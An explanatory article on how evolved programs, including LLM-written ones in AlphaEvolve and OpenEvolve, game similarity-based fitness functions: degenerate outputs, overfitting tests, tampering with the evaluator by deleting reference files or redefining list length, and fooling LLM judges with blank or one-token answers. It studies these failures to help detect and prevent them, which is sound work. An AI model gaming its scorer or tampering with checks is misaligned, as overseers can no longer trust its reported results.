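# How evolved programs exploit similarity-based fitness functions, and how to detect and prevent it

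## How programs are evolved against a similarity score

Genetic programming produces computer programs by breeding them. A computer holds a collection of programs, makes altered and recombined copies, runs and scores each copy, and builds the next collection mainly from the high scorers. A person writes the fitness function, the rule that turns a program's behaviour into a score, but doesn't write the finished program by hand. The search has no measure of success other than this score.

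Designers often have examples of correct output, and the natural fitness function then scores a program by how close its output comes to the correct one. Some programs exploit this function, scoring well without doing the task the designer intended. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that had surprised the people running them. They judged that the most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

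### One cycle of the search

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes GenProg, a system that repairs bugs in C programs and clearly illustrates the classical procedure. The user supplies a faulty program, some tests it passes and at least one it fails. GenProg then creates a population of variants of the faulty program. Each variant is a candidate, meaning a program that the search produces for scoring.

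GenProg first compiles each candidate, runs it on the tests, and computes its fitness as a weighted sum of the tests it passes. It then discards candidates that don't compile or that pass no tests. It draws parents at random from the rest, with probability proportional to fitness, so a candidate that passes more tests tends to leave more descendants.

Crossover then cuts two parents at the same point and exchanges the statements after the cut. For example, cutting parents P1 P2 P3 P4 and Q1 Q2 Q3 Q4 in the middle yields P1 P2 Q3 Q4 and Q1 Q2 P3 P4. Mutation then picks an occasional statement and, with equal odds, deletes it, swaps it with another, or inserts a second statement after it. GenProg aims these changes mostly at statements that run during the failing test but not during the passing ones. It then scores the new population and repeats the process until a candidate passes every test.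 On ten C programs totaling 63,000 lines, a successful repair took under 200 seconds on average.

In this cycle, GenProg's only information about what the program should do comes from the tests, so it cannot account for any part of the job they leave out.

### The similarity score

A pass-or-fail test gives the search little guidance, because a candidate that is off by one digit fails just like one that prints gibberish. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematician who had this problem with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. The task was to cut every edge of a geometric object with as few flat cuts as possible. The search found the easy answers and then stalled, because the score didn't show whether a new attempt was closer to succeeding. The mathematician asked for partial credit, but noted in the same conversation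 that cutting 99% of the edges in this kind of problem is very different from cutting all of them.

Partial credit sometimes helps. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another. A score that varied smoothly with the distances between the cylinders worked better than counting the touching cylinders.

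A similarity-based fitness function gives partial credit for nearness to a known answer. Take a set of inputs x_i and, for each input, a reference r_i, which is the stored or computed correct output. Choose a similarity measure d, a formula that returns zero when two outputs agree and a larger number the further apart they are. The fitness of a program p is then

f(p) = −Σ d(p(x_i), r_i)

where the sum runs over all the inputs. The minus sign makes small distances into high scores, and the best possible score is zero. If d returns 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else, f(p) is just minus the number of failed tests, so pass-or-fail scoring is a special case. Other choices of d, such as the absolute difference between two numbers, also rank the near misses.

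Suppose the task is to count the errors in a log file, and d is the absolute difference between a program's answer and the correct count. There are four logs, with correct counts of 0, 2, 0 and 1. Candidate A counts the lines that contain the word "error". Every log ends with the line "error check complete", so A's answer is always one too high. Candidate B ignores the log and returns 0.

| Log | Reference | Output of A | Distance for A | Output of B | Distance for B |
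|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitness | | | −4 | | −3 |

B scores higher, so the search will breed from it more often, although A needs only one subtraction to be perfect and B does not read its input. The result depends on the logs as much as on the formula. With five errors in every log, A would still score −4 and B would score −20.

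The formula also leaves out the evaluator, which is the code, files and machines used to compute f(p). The evaluator starts the candidate, passes it an input, collects the output, fetches the reference, calculates the distance and records the total. The reference r_i is fixed in the formula, but a real evaluator may store it in a text file on a disk the candidate can write to.

### When a language model writes the mutations

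GenProg's mutations only rearrange statements that the program already contains. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, instead uses a large language model to write new code, a method generally called LLM-driven program evolution. According to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues), the system samples programs, usually two, from its archive of scored candidates, favoring high scorers. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, and the model writes the next version. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single short function. An open-source implementation, *OpenEvolve* (2025), appeared the same month as AlphaEvolve.

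The cycle is the same as before, but the edits are different. Georgiev and colleagues describe them as changes that respect the code's syntax and build on the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice, "not random character flips". They are purposeful in that the prompt contains a goal and the model writes code aimed at it. The model has also learned from much existing code, including test code, so its edits can use how tests usually measure things.

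The prompt may also include feedback from running earlier programs, as AlphaEvolve's prompts usually do. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) formally describes the evaluator in these systems as returning a score along with other material, such as logs and execution traces. This feedback helps a model fix mistakes, but an error message from the scoring code can also reveal what that code does and doesn't check.

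Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They report that exploits were a frequent failure and were "particularly ingenious" because a language model writes the mutations. One participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". They don't report a rate, so we can't tell from the study how much more often this happens than in classical genetic programming.

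Most model-written edits are more routine than that. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) sorted the edits from 121 runs of four such systems into nine types, and the most common was adjusting numerical settings. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run.

### Three kinds of exploit

It is useful to sort exploits by what the candidate gets wrong, because a defence against one kind may do nothing against another.

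A degenerate solution is a trivial output that scores well on the measure, such as an empty output, a constant or a copy of the input. Candidate B is an example. Lehman and colleagues retell a real case from a test of GenProg at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting routine, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the routine's output were in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The evaluator worked as its designers had written it, but they had chosen a flawed measure.

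A candidate can also give correct, non-trivial answers on the test cases but fail on other inputs. Weimer and colleagues illustrate this with a program that should compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The original loops forever when the first number is 0, so one test checks that it prints 55 when given 0 and 55. A variant that always prints the second number passes this test, but given 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. The problem here is too few test cases, not a flawed measure. A language model can even write the expected outputs directly into the program, a risk identified in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026).

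Evolved programs can also fit features of a test other than its particular answers. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters had presented the two in strict alternation, so the networks evolved to eat every other object, regardless of what it was. Georgiev and colleagues encountered a similar problem in mathematics. Some of their problems required a condition such as positivity to hold everywhere, but the evaluator could only approximate this with a finite check. For example, a function can be positive at every point on a grid but negative between those points.

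In evaluator tampering, a candidate changes the reference, the scorer or something around them, while its answers may be no better than before. In another GenProg experiment, a candidate deleted the files that held the references, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores.

Programs can tamper with their scoring even when the scoring code is write-protected. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function that its user supplies, but one of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that it had created a new type of list and, in the participant's words, "updated the meaning of length". These evaluation functions are written in Python, where getting an object's length runs code that belongs to the object. A scorer that measures the length of whatever the candidate returns can therefore run the candidate's code during its own calculation. This case fits better under tampering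 than under odd outputs because the gain comes from changing how the scorer measures the list, not from improving the list itself.

More test cases would expose the false divisor program immediately, but they would not stop a candidate from deleting the references. They also would not have caught the empty list, because an empty list is sorted whatever the input was.

### Accidents and discoveries

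The general principle is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Evolutionary search puts a measure under heavy pressure because it may try thousands of candidates and keeps those that score well. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the real goal. Returning an empty list takes one line, while repairing a sorting routine may take several changes that have to work together. Once an exploit has a high score, selection spreads it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents until the rest of the search is effectively meaningless.

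None of this requires an intention to cheat, because selection depends only on a program's score and not on how the program got it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers used OpenEvolve to look for ways of saving memory when a language model reads a long text. The model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word), and each candidate program had to choose which tokens to keep. The evaluator then tested how well the model still answered questions about the text. One mutation dropped the few characters of code that cut the ranked list of tokens down to the permitted number, so the candidate kept every token and received an artificially high score. A language model wrote that edit, but a random deletion could have had the same effect.

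An exploit can look like a simple mistake or like a breakthrough, and an unexpected program with a high score is sometimes a real breakthrough. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on an algorithm that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Anyone can work through the algebra and confirm, without AlphaEvolve's evaluator, that the procedure gives the right product for all such matrices. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, argues that the same process of optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits. If this is right, neither a program's score nor its strangeness is enough to tell which it is, and someone has to check the program against the task itself.

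That check is only as clear as the definition of the task. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that beat two earlier designs, both thought likely to be optimal, by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, and nobody had thought to specify a maximum thickness.

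## How deleting the reference file earned a perfect score

In two short accounts of the GenProg candidate that deleted its references, the deletion earned a perfect score, but the accounts imply different faults in the scoring code.

### The accounts of the deletion

Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, described the case on a single slide in his 2013 keynote lecture, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. The slide is about a version of GenProg that repaired compiled programs instead of source code. The test compared the candidate's output file, your-output.txt, with the reference file, trusted-output.txt. GenProg's fix, in Weimer's words, was "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing".

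Lehman and colleagues report that the fitness function rewarded candidates whose output was close to the target output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scorers appeared at once. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

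Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for this story. That paper describes a similar system but doesn't mention the deletion. Schulte and colleagues evolved lists of assembly instructions, the low-level steps into which a compiler translates a program. Because a mutated program might execute arbitrary code, they ran each candidate in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the program away from the real one. They also left two programs out of their experiments because the tests didn't sufficiently isolate runaway candidates. However, their fitness function counted passed tests, whereas Lehman and colleagues describe a score based on the size of a difference, so the deletion may have happened in a different experiment.

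The virtual machine would not necessarily have prevented the deletion. It protects the host computer, but a candidate can still reach references stored inside the virtual machine with it.

The gap in the citation is only a weak reason to doubt the story. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer are all co-authors of the collection by Lehman and colleagues, so its account is first-hand but not independent of Weimer's slide. Neither account gives the name of the program under repair, the scoring code or the instructions that removed the files. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, doesn't mention the deletion. GenProg judged candidates by tests alone, so it couldn't reject a broken program that passed them.

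### How a missing file becomes a perfect match

Deleting the file could raise the score only because the evaluator failed open, meaning it gave a good score when something it needed for the check was missing. The pseudocode below illustrates how this can happen, but it is not GenProg's code.

```
function read_lines(path):
    if there is no file at path:
        return an empty list          # the fault
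    return the lines of the file

function distance(output_path, reference_path):
    output    = read_lines(output_path)
    reference = read_lines(reference_path)
    errors = 0
    for each position i in reference:
        if output has no line i, or output[i] differs from reference[i]:
            errors = errors + 1
    return errors
```

The marked line looks harmless because it makes sense for the candidate's own file. If a candidate crashes before writing anything, its output is treated as empty, and it gets an error for every line of the reference. But the programmer also uses the same function to read the reference. If that file is missing, the reference becomes an empty list, the loop has no positions to visit, and the distance is zero for any output.

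This one-way comparison checks whether each reference line appears in the output but ignores extra lines. A two-way comparison would also add an error for each extra line. The table shows both versions for a reference whose three lines are 2, 5 and 9.

| Output | One-way, reference present | One-way, reference missing | Two-way, reference present | Two-way, reference missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
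| 2, 5, 9 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5, 9, 2 (wrong) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The one-way version fits the account by Lehman and colleagues, in which every candidate scored perfectly whatever it printed. The two-way version fits Weimer's slide better, because there the candidate has to delete the reference and print nothing. Under that version, once the reference was gone, a correct program would score worse than one that printed nothing. Both accounts can be accurate if the comparison was one-way and the program that deleted the reference happened to print nothing, which would not have affected its score. An evaluator that calls a separate comparison tool and counts the tool's failure as "no difference found" would have the same effect as the one-way version.

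An ordinary trial of the evaluator would miss the fault in either version. Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program can pass a test, but an empty program fails this one as long as the reference file exists.

To fix this, the evaluator should give a candidate a bad score if it fails to produce an output file, but stop the run if the reference file is missing, because then the evaluation itself has failed. Giving the worst possible score for a missing reference would prevent false perfect scores, but one deletion would still make all later scores equal.

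### Two ways an exploit spreads

Most exploits spread by inheritance, as any other successful trait does. Schulte and colleagues kept populations of 40 candidates and chose parents by tournament, which means drawing three candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose that a share x of the population has an exploit that beats every honest candidate. A tournament picks an honest candidate only if all three draws are honest, which has probability (1 − x)^3. The exploit's expected share among the parents is therefore

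1 − (1 − x)^3

One exploit among 40 candidates makes up 2.5% of the population. If its copies stay intact, its share rises over five rounds to about 7%, 20%, 50%, 87% and 99.8%. After t rounds, the honest share is the original honest share raised to the power 3^t, so the takeover starts slowly and finishes fast.

These are averages, and a single candidate still has about a 5% chance of being missed by all 40 tournaments in the first round.

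Mutation can also break the exploit. If only a fraction q of the copies keep it, the share after each round is q times the figure above. The exploit levels off at about 90% of the population when q is 0.9, and at about 38% when q is 0.5. Below one third it tends to die out, because a rare winner gets about three descendants on average, and fewer than one of them keeps the exploit. Schulte and colleagues made 90% of their new candidates by mutation, so this matters in practice. Le Goues and colleagues estimate that about 30% of mutations in source code leave the whole program working. An exploit should survive more often than that, because it needs only its own few instructions intact and most mutations fall elsewhere.

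The deletion spread differently, through shared state: data that every evaluation reads and that a candidate was able to change. One deletion raised the scores of candidates that had inherited nothing from the program that made it. Lehman and colleagues write that the perfect programs appeared "seemingly out of nowhere", as one would expect. Tournaments of three can, on average, at most triple a rare exploit's share of the population in a round, but a change to a shared file can affect the whole population in a single round.

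When all scores are equal, selection can't favor better programs, and the winner of each tournament is random. Partial repairs that took many generations to build can disappear by chance, and harmful mutations are as likely to be passed on as useful ones. The program that deleted the files has no advantage over the others and may soon vanish from the population, but the scores stay perfect because the files are still missing.

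The order of evaluation also matters, because only the candidates that ran before the deletion have valid scores. All later candidates have perfect scores, so if the search draws parents from an archive, they will outrank every earlier candidate, however good it was. With a two-way comparison, scores would still differ after the deletion, but the candidates that print nothing would score highest.

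### Why a larger search carries more risk

An exploit has to arise before it can spread. Suppose that each candidate has a probability p of being one. The probability that N candidates include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. Let p be one in 100,000. A trial run of 1,000 candidates has a 1% chance of meeting the exploit. For 10,000 candidates the chance is 9.5%, for 100,000 it is 63%, and for a million it is almost certain.

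Schulte and colleagues ran small experiments by this standard. Each run scored about 40 candidates per generation for at most 10 generations, or about 400 programs, so such an exploit would turn up in about one run in 250. But they made 100 runs for each program they repaired. If every run went to its limit, they would score 40,000 candidates per repaired program, with a 33% chance that at least one used such an exploit.

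Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about best-of-n sampling, where a language model produces n answers and a scorer keeps the highest-scoring one. Whether the sampling finds a rare exploit depends on n and on how often the model produces that exploit. The arithmetic fits best-of-n sampling better than evolution because it assumes independent draws with a constant p. In an evolutionary search, if an exploit needs two changes and the first has already spread, p is much higher than at the start. A language model that sees the first change in its prompt may also be more likely to write the second.

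### Score as true value plus error

The same risk exists when the evaluator makes many small errors instead of one large one. Let V be a candidate's true value, meaning how well it does the intended task, and let E be the evaluator's error. The score is

S = V + E

An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm because, as Wahi notes, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. But when errors differ between candidates, picking the highest score partly selects for high E. The damage depends mainly on how often very large errors occur and whether they fall on good or bad candidates.

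#### Normal errors

Suppose first that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, half of any score is then true value and half is error, so a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2.

A larger search still finds a better program here. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the expected maximum of N independent draws from this bell curve grows like the square root of 2 ln N. In this example, the best scorer of 100 candidates has an expected true value of about 1.8, and the best scorer of 10,000 about 2.7. In both cases, the best scorer's score is about twice its true value, so the designer will overestimate it.

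*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result of this kind. It models selection as accepting only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t. As t rises without limit, so does the expected true value of the accepted candidates, if three conditions hold. The conditions are that the true value V and the error E are independent, that V has a finite mean but no upper bound, and that very large errors are so rare that the ratio P(E > t + 1)/P(E > t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal distribution.

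*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that when true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers falls towards zero as the cutoff rises, though extremely slowly. The top scorers are still good as a group, but their scores become a less reliable guide to which of them is best.

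#### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that selection can then become no better than picking a program at random. They again assume that V and E are independent and that V has a finite mean, and they add that E is subexponential, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and that the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of E. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates.

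El-Mhamdi and Hoang model true values as uniform between 0 and 1 and errors as following a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability density of an error x is proportional to x^(−β), with β above 3. As selection tightens, the expected true value first rises, then drops sharply back to where it began. Among the top scorers, higher scores are associated with lower true values.

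This reversal happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score, so when it does, it tends to overshoot by more.

With exponential errors, which lie on the border between light and heavy tails, they find that the true value of the accepted candidates levels off instead of falling. The outcome depends on how the tails of the true values and the errors compare, so the score remains an excellent guide when both follow power laws and the errors have the thinner tail.

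El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If score and true value have a correlation ρ over all candidates, keeping a smaller fraction than the square root of 1/ρ² − 1 can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, this is the top 14%. An evolutionary search that keeps one program out of 10,000 selects a far smaller fraction. The limit is a rule of thumb from their particular distributions, but it shows that a high correlation on ordinary candidates is weak evidence about the winner.

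#### Errors that favour bad candidates

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in these theorems. Under independence, a good program and a bad one are equally likely to get a large undeserved bonus, but an exploit is by definition a bad program with a large bonus.

Kwa and colleagues show how easily the favorable result for light-tailed errors can fail. In their example, the true value V is normal with variance 1. The evaluator makes no error on candidates with V below −1 or above 1, but makes normal errors with variance 4 on the mediocre candidates in between. The error averages zero at every true value. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from the mediocre group, so the expected true value of the accepted candidates cannot exceed 1 in the limit.

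Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If V and E are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the candidates that score above a high threshold m have an expected true value of about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi state this for the case where V varies more than E. The expression is then positive, and stricter selection always helps. Otherwise, it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −m/4, so raising the threshold always makes the accepted programs worse, even though the errors are normally distributed. The negative covariance means that large errors occur mostly in bad candidates.

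The outcome is worse in their heavy-tailed example, where low-value candidates tend to get the largest errors and selection pushes the expected true value to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error tail is lighter, so tail weight isn't a sufficient guide when value and error depend on each other. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which reviews earlier results of this kind, cautions that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions.

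Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat a case closer to program search, in which each candidate is simply correct or incorrect. They give each group its own normal distribution of scores. Suppose that correct candidates have the higher mean score (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). In a small sample, the higher mean usually decides the winner. A large sample reaches far into both tails, and there the more variable group wins. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

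N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point is about 3,000 candidates when the means are 2 points apart and about 7 when they are 1 point apart. The formula assumes independent draws and only approximates the best sample size, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the gap between the means.

A small simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows such a reversal. A filter rejects 60% of the candidates and accepts the other 40%. Safe candidates, with a true value of 0.8, make up 39% of the total, and unsafe ones accepted by mistake, with a true value of 0.2, make up 1%. The score overestimates both groups, but the overestimates have a much heavier tail in the unsafe group. With one candidate to choose from, the selected candidate is unsafe 2.3% of the time. With 8,192, it is unsafe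 99.96% of the time, and the average true value falls from about 0.79 to 0.20. The effect depends on both unsafe candidates passing the filter and their overestimates having the heavier tail.

True value doesn't necessarily fall as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

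#### A rare exploit in the model

Deletion gives a very few candidates an enormous bonus while nearly all the others get an accurate score, so the errors don't follow a smooth curve. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that true values follow the standard bell curve, and that the evaluator measures them without error except in one candidate out of 100,000. That candidate scores 10 whatever its true value, which averages 0, and the search returns the highest scorer.

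| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The average true value rises and then collapses, while the winning score keeps improving. The two columns are nearly identical up to 1,000 candidates, so a designer who tests the search at that size will probably see nothing wrong. These errors never exceed a fixed limit, so they are not strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded error can behave like a heavy-tailed one in practice if it reaches large enough values.

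Sampling is a poor way to check an evaluator for such a flaw. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are neural networks trained to score text. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, one model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable evidence about common errors, but a sample of that size would miss a one-in-100,000 exploit 85% of the time. They acknowledge that sampling is inefficient at probing the extreme tail, so they also ran an optimiser that searched directly for text with a high reward.

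These calculations describe one round of selection from independent candidates. In evolution, a large error that helps a candidate win can pass to its descendants, so it doesn't have to occur again by chance.

Similarity-based fitness also cannot exceed zero, the score for an exact match, so no threshold can rise indefinitely, and the limits in the theorems are only a guide. Among programs that fake a perfect score, those with the lowest true values have the largest errors. The error is +50 for a program with a true value of −50, but only +2 for one with a true value of −2.

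The proportion of perfect scores that come from real solutions matters because GenProg stops at the first candidate that passes every test. Suppose that one candidate in 10 million really solves the task and one in 100,000 is an exploit. Then about 99% of the candidates that earn a perfect score by themselves are exploits, whatever the size of the search.

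## Choosing a similarity measure

The deletion worked because of a fault in the scoring code. A trivial output can also beat a real attempt when every file is in place and the code is correct, because each similarity measure compares only some features of the output with the reference. Before a search, a designer can work out the best score a program can get without reading its input. Early attempts at the task have to beat that score, or selection will favor the trivial program, as it did with the log counter that always returned 0.

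### Pixel agreement and squared error

Pixel agreement is the number of matching pixels divided by the total number of pixels. If the target is a black image of 100 × 100 pixels with a white shape covering 500 of them (5%), an all-black image gets only those 500 wrong, so it agrees on 95%. If a program draws exactly the right shape but puts it where it doesn't overlap the target shape, it misses the 500 pixels that should be white and whitens 500 that should be black, so it agrees on only 90%.

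More generally, let the shape cover a share w of the image, and let the drawn copy overlap the proper place by a fraction o. The agreement is then

1 − 2w(1 − o)

while a blank image scores 1 − w. The copy wins only if o is more than one half, whatever the size of the shape. A search that starts with the shape far away gets no credit for moving it closer until the two positions touch, and even then a blank image scores higher until they overlap by half.

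Mean squared error, the usual choice for lists of numbers, has a similar weakness. For an output y and a reference r with n numbers each, it is

(1/n) Σ (y_i − r_i)²

Under mean squared error, the best constant output is the average of the target, and its error is the target's variance. For the target (1, 2, 3, 4), the constant 2.5 has an error of 1.25. The output (101, 102, 103, 104) has an error of 10,000, although subtracting 100 from each value would match the target exactly.

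Squared error also rewards predictions that fall between the likely values. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), guessing either one has an expected error of 0.5, while mid-grey always has an error of 0.25, so programs scored this way tend to produce blurred images. With absolute error, the best constant is the median instead of the average. In the log example, no constant has a total error below 3, so candidate B already had the best score possible without reading the logs.

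Sometimes a program achieves real similarity in a way the designer didn't want. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment with CycleGAN, a neural network system that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again. Its training score included the similarity between the original photograph and the one rebuilt from the map. The network hid details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint for people to notice. A white roof with black dots became a plain grey patch on the map, yet the dots reappeared in the rebuilt photograph. Because the similarity measure compared only the two photographs, it didn't penalize the network for hiding details in the map.

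### Correlation and cosine similarity

Correlation measures whether two lists rise and fall together. With ȳ and r̄ for the averages of the output and the reference, it is

Σ(y_i − ȳ)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(y_i − ȳ)² · Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset, and the division removes any positive scale factor. Cosine similarity leaves out the subtraction:

Σ y_i r_i / √(Σ y_i² · Σ r_i²)

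Cosine similarity ignores differences in scale but not in offset. When every number in the target is positive, an output that repeats any one positive number has a high cosine similarity to it. The table compares four outputs for the target (1, 2, 3, 4).

| Output | Mean squared error | Correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.25 | undefined | 0.91 |
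| 101, 102, 103, 104 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 7.35 | 1 | 1 |

The perfect correlation of (101, 102, 103, 104) with the target is a problem if the numbers are drug doses, but it helps if the designer mainly wants the pattern and can correct the offset afterwards. The search then keeps a program that only needs a constant subtracted from its output.

A single extreme value can also dominate a correlation. For the reference (1, 2, 3, 4, 100), the output (4, 3, 2, 1, 100) has a correlation of 0.999, although its first four numbers are in reverse order. A program can get almost the full score by getting the large number right.

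### Measures for text

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. It is at least the difference between the strings' lengths and at most the length of the longer string. An empty string is therefore 10 edits away from a 10-character target, while any 25-character output is at least 15 edits away. For example, if the target is "wavelength", the output "The answer is: wavelength" is 15 edits away, so it scores worse than an empty output even though it contains the right answer.

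Dividing by the length of the longer string solves this problem. The empty string then gets the worst possible value, 1, and the full sentence gets 0.6. But division doesn't help when the reference is nearly the same as the input. Suppose the task is to correct three wrong letters in a 1,000-character document. A program that copies its input has a distance of 3, while one that corrects all three letters but damages four others has a distance of 4.

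N-gram overlap counts shared runs of n words. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. Precision alone rewards a very short output of common words, and recall alone rewards printing a whole dictionary. Designers often combine the two as

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

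Suppose the reference is "the pump is not running" and the measure compares single words. The output "the pump is running" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F of 0.89, although it means the opposite. The single word "the" has an F of 0.33. The paraphrase "it has stopped" has an F of 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Embedding similarity is meant to recognise paraphrases. A neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is usually the cosine similarity between the two lists. Texts about the same subject tend to get similar embeddings, so a fluent text on the right topic can score well even if it has a wrong number or is missing a "not".

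Vague text has an advantage under this measure too. Suppose that every embedding is the sum of two equally long parts, one common to all texts and one specific to that text, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but a generic text with only the common part has a similarity of 0.71 to every reference. As with the constant 2.5, a program that cannot work out the answer scores higher with an average output than with a specific guess. Subtracting the average embedding from every text's embedding before the comparison removes this advantage, but does not solve the problem of the missing "not".

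### A language model as judge

A language model can also do the comparison itself. It takes the question, the reference and the candidate's output, and returns yes or no. It can accept a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference, but a designer can't calculate the best trivial output from a formula and has to find it by testing some.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, submitted ten worthless answers, such as a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", to LLM judges that were also given the correct answer. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the problems in a school mathematics set. On questions from mixed subjects, the average acceptance rate for the ten answers was 66.2% for Llama 3 70B, 10.4% for GPT-4o and 0.7% for Claude 4. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones,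 and neither asking the judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably prevented these errors.

Newer judges still differ widely in how often they accept worthless answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested seven judges with 14 such answers to 471 mathematics problems. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of the problems, while xVerify, despite being a very small model, accepted none of the 14 answers on more than 0.4%. Accuracy on normal answers did not reliably predict this weakness. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on them than the model it was built from (0.979 against 0.933), but the older model accepted "{" on only 13% of the problems.

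Judges that compare two answers have a similar problem. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model picks the better of two responses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a program reached an 86.5% win rate on this test by giving the same irrelevant response to every instruction. A false comment may be enough to mislead a judge that reads source code, as in a case Dharna and colleagues describe.

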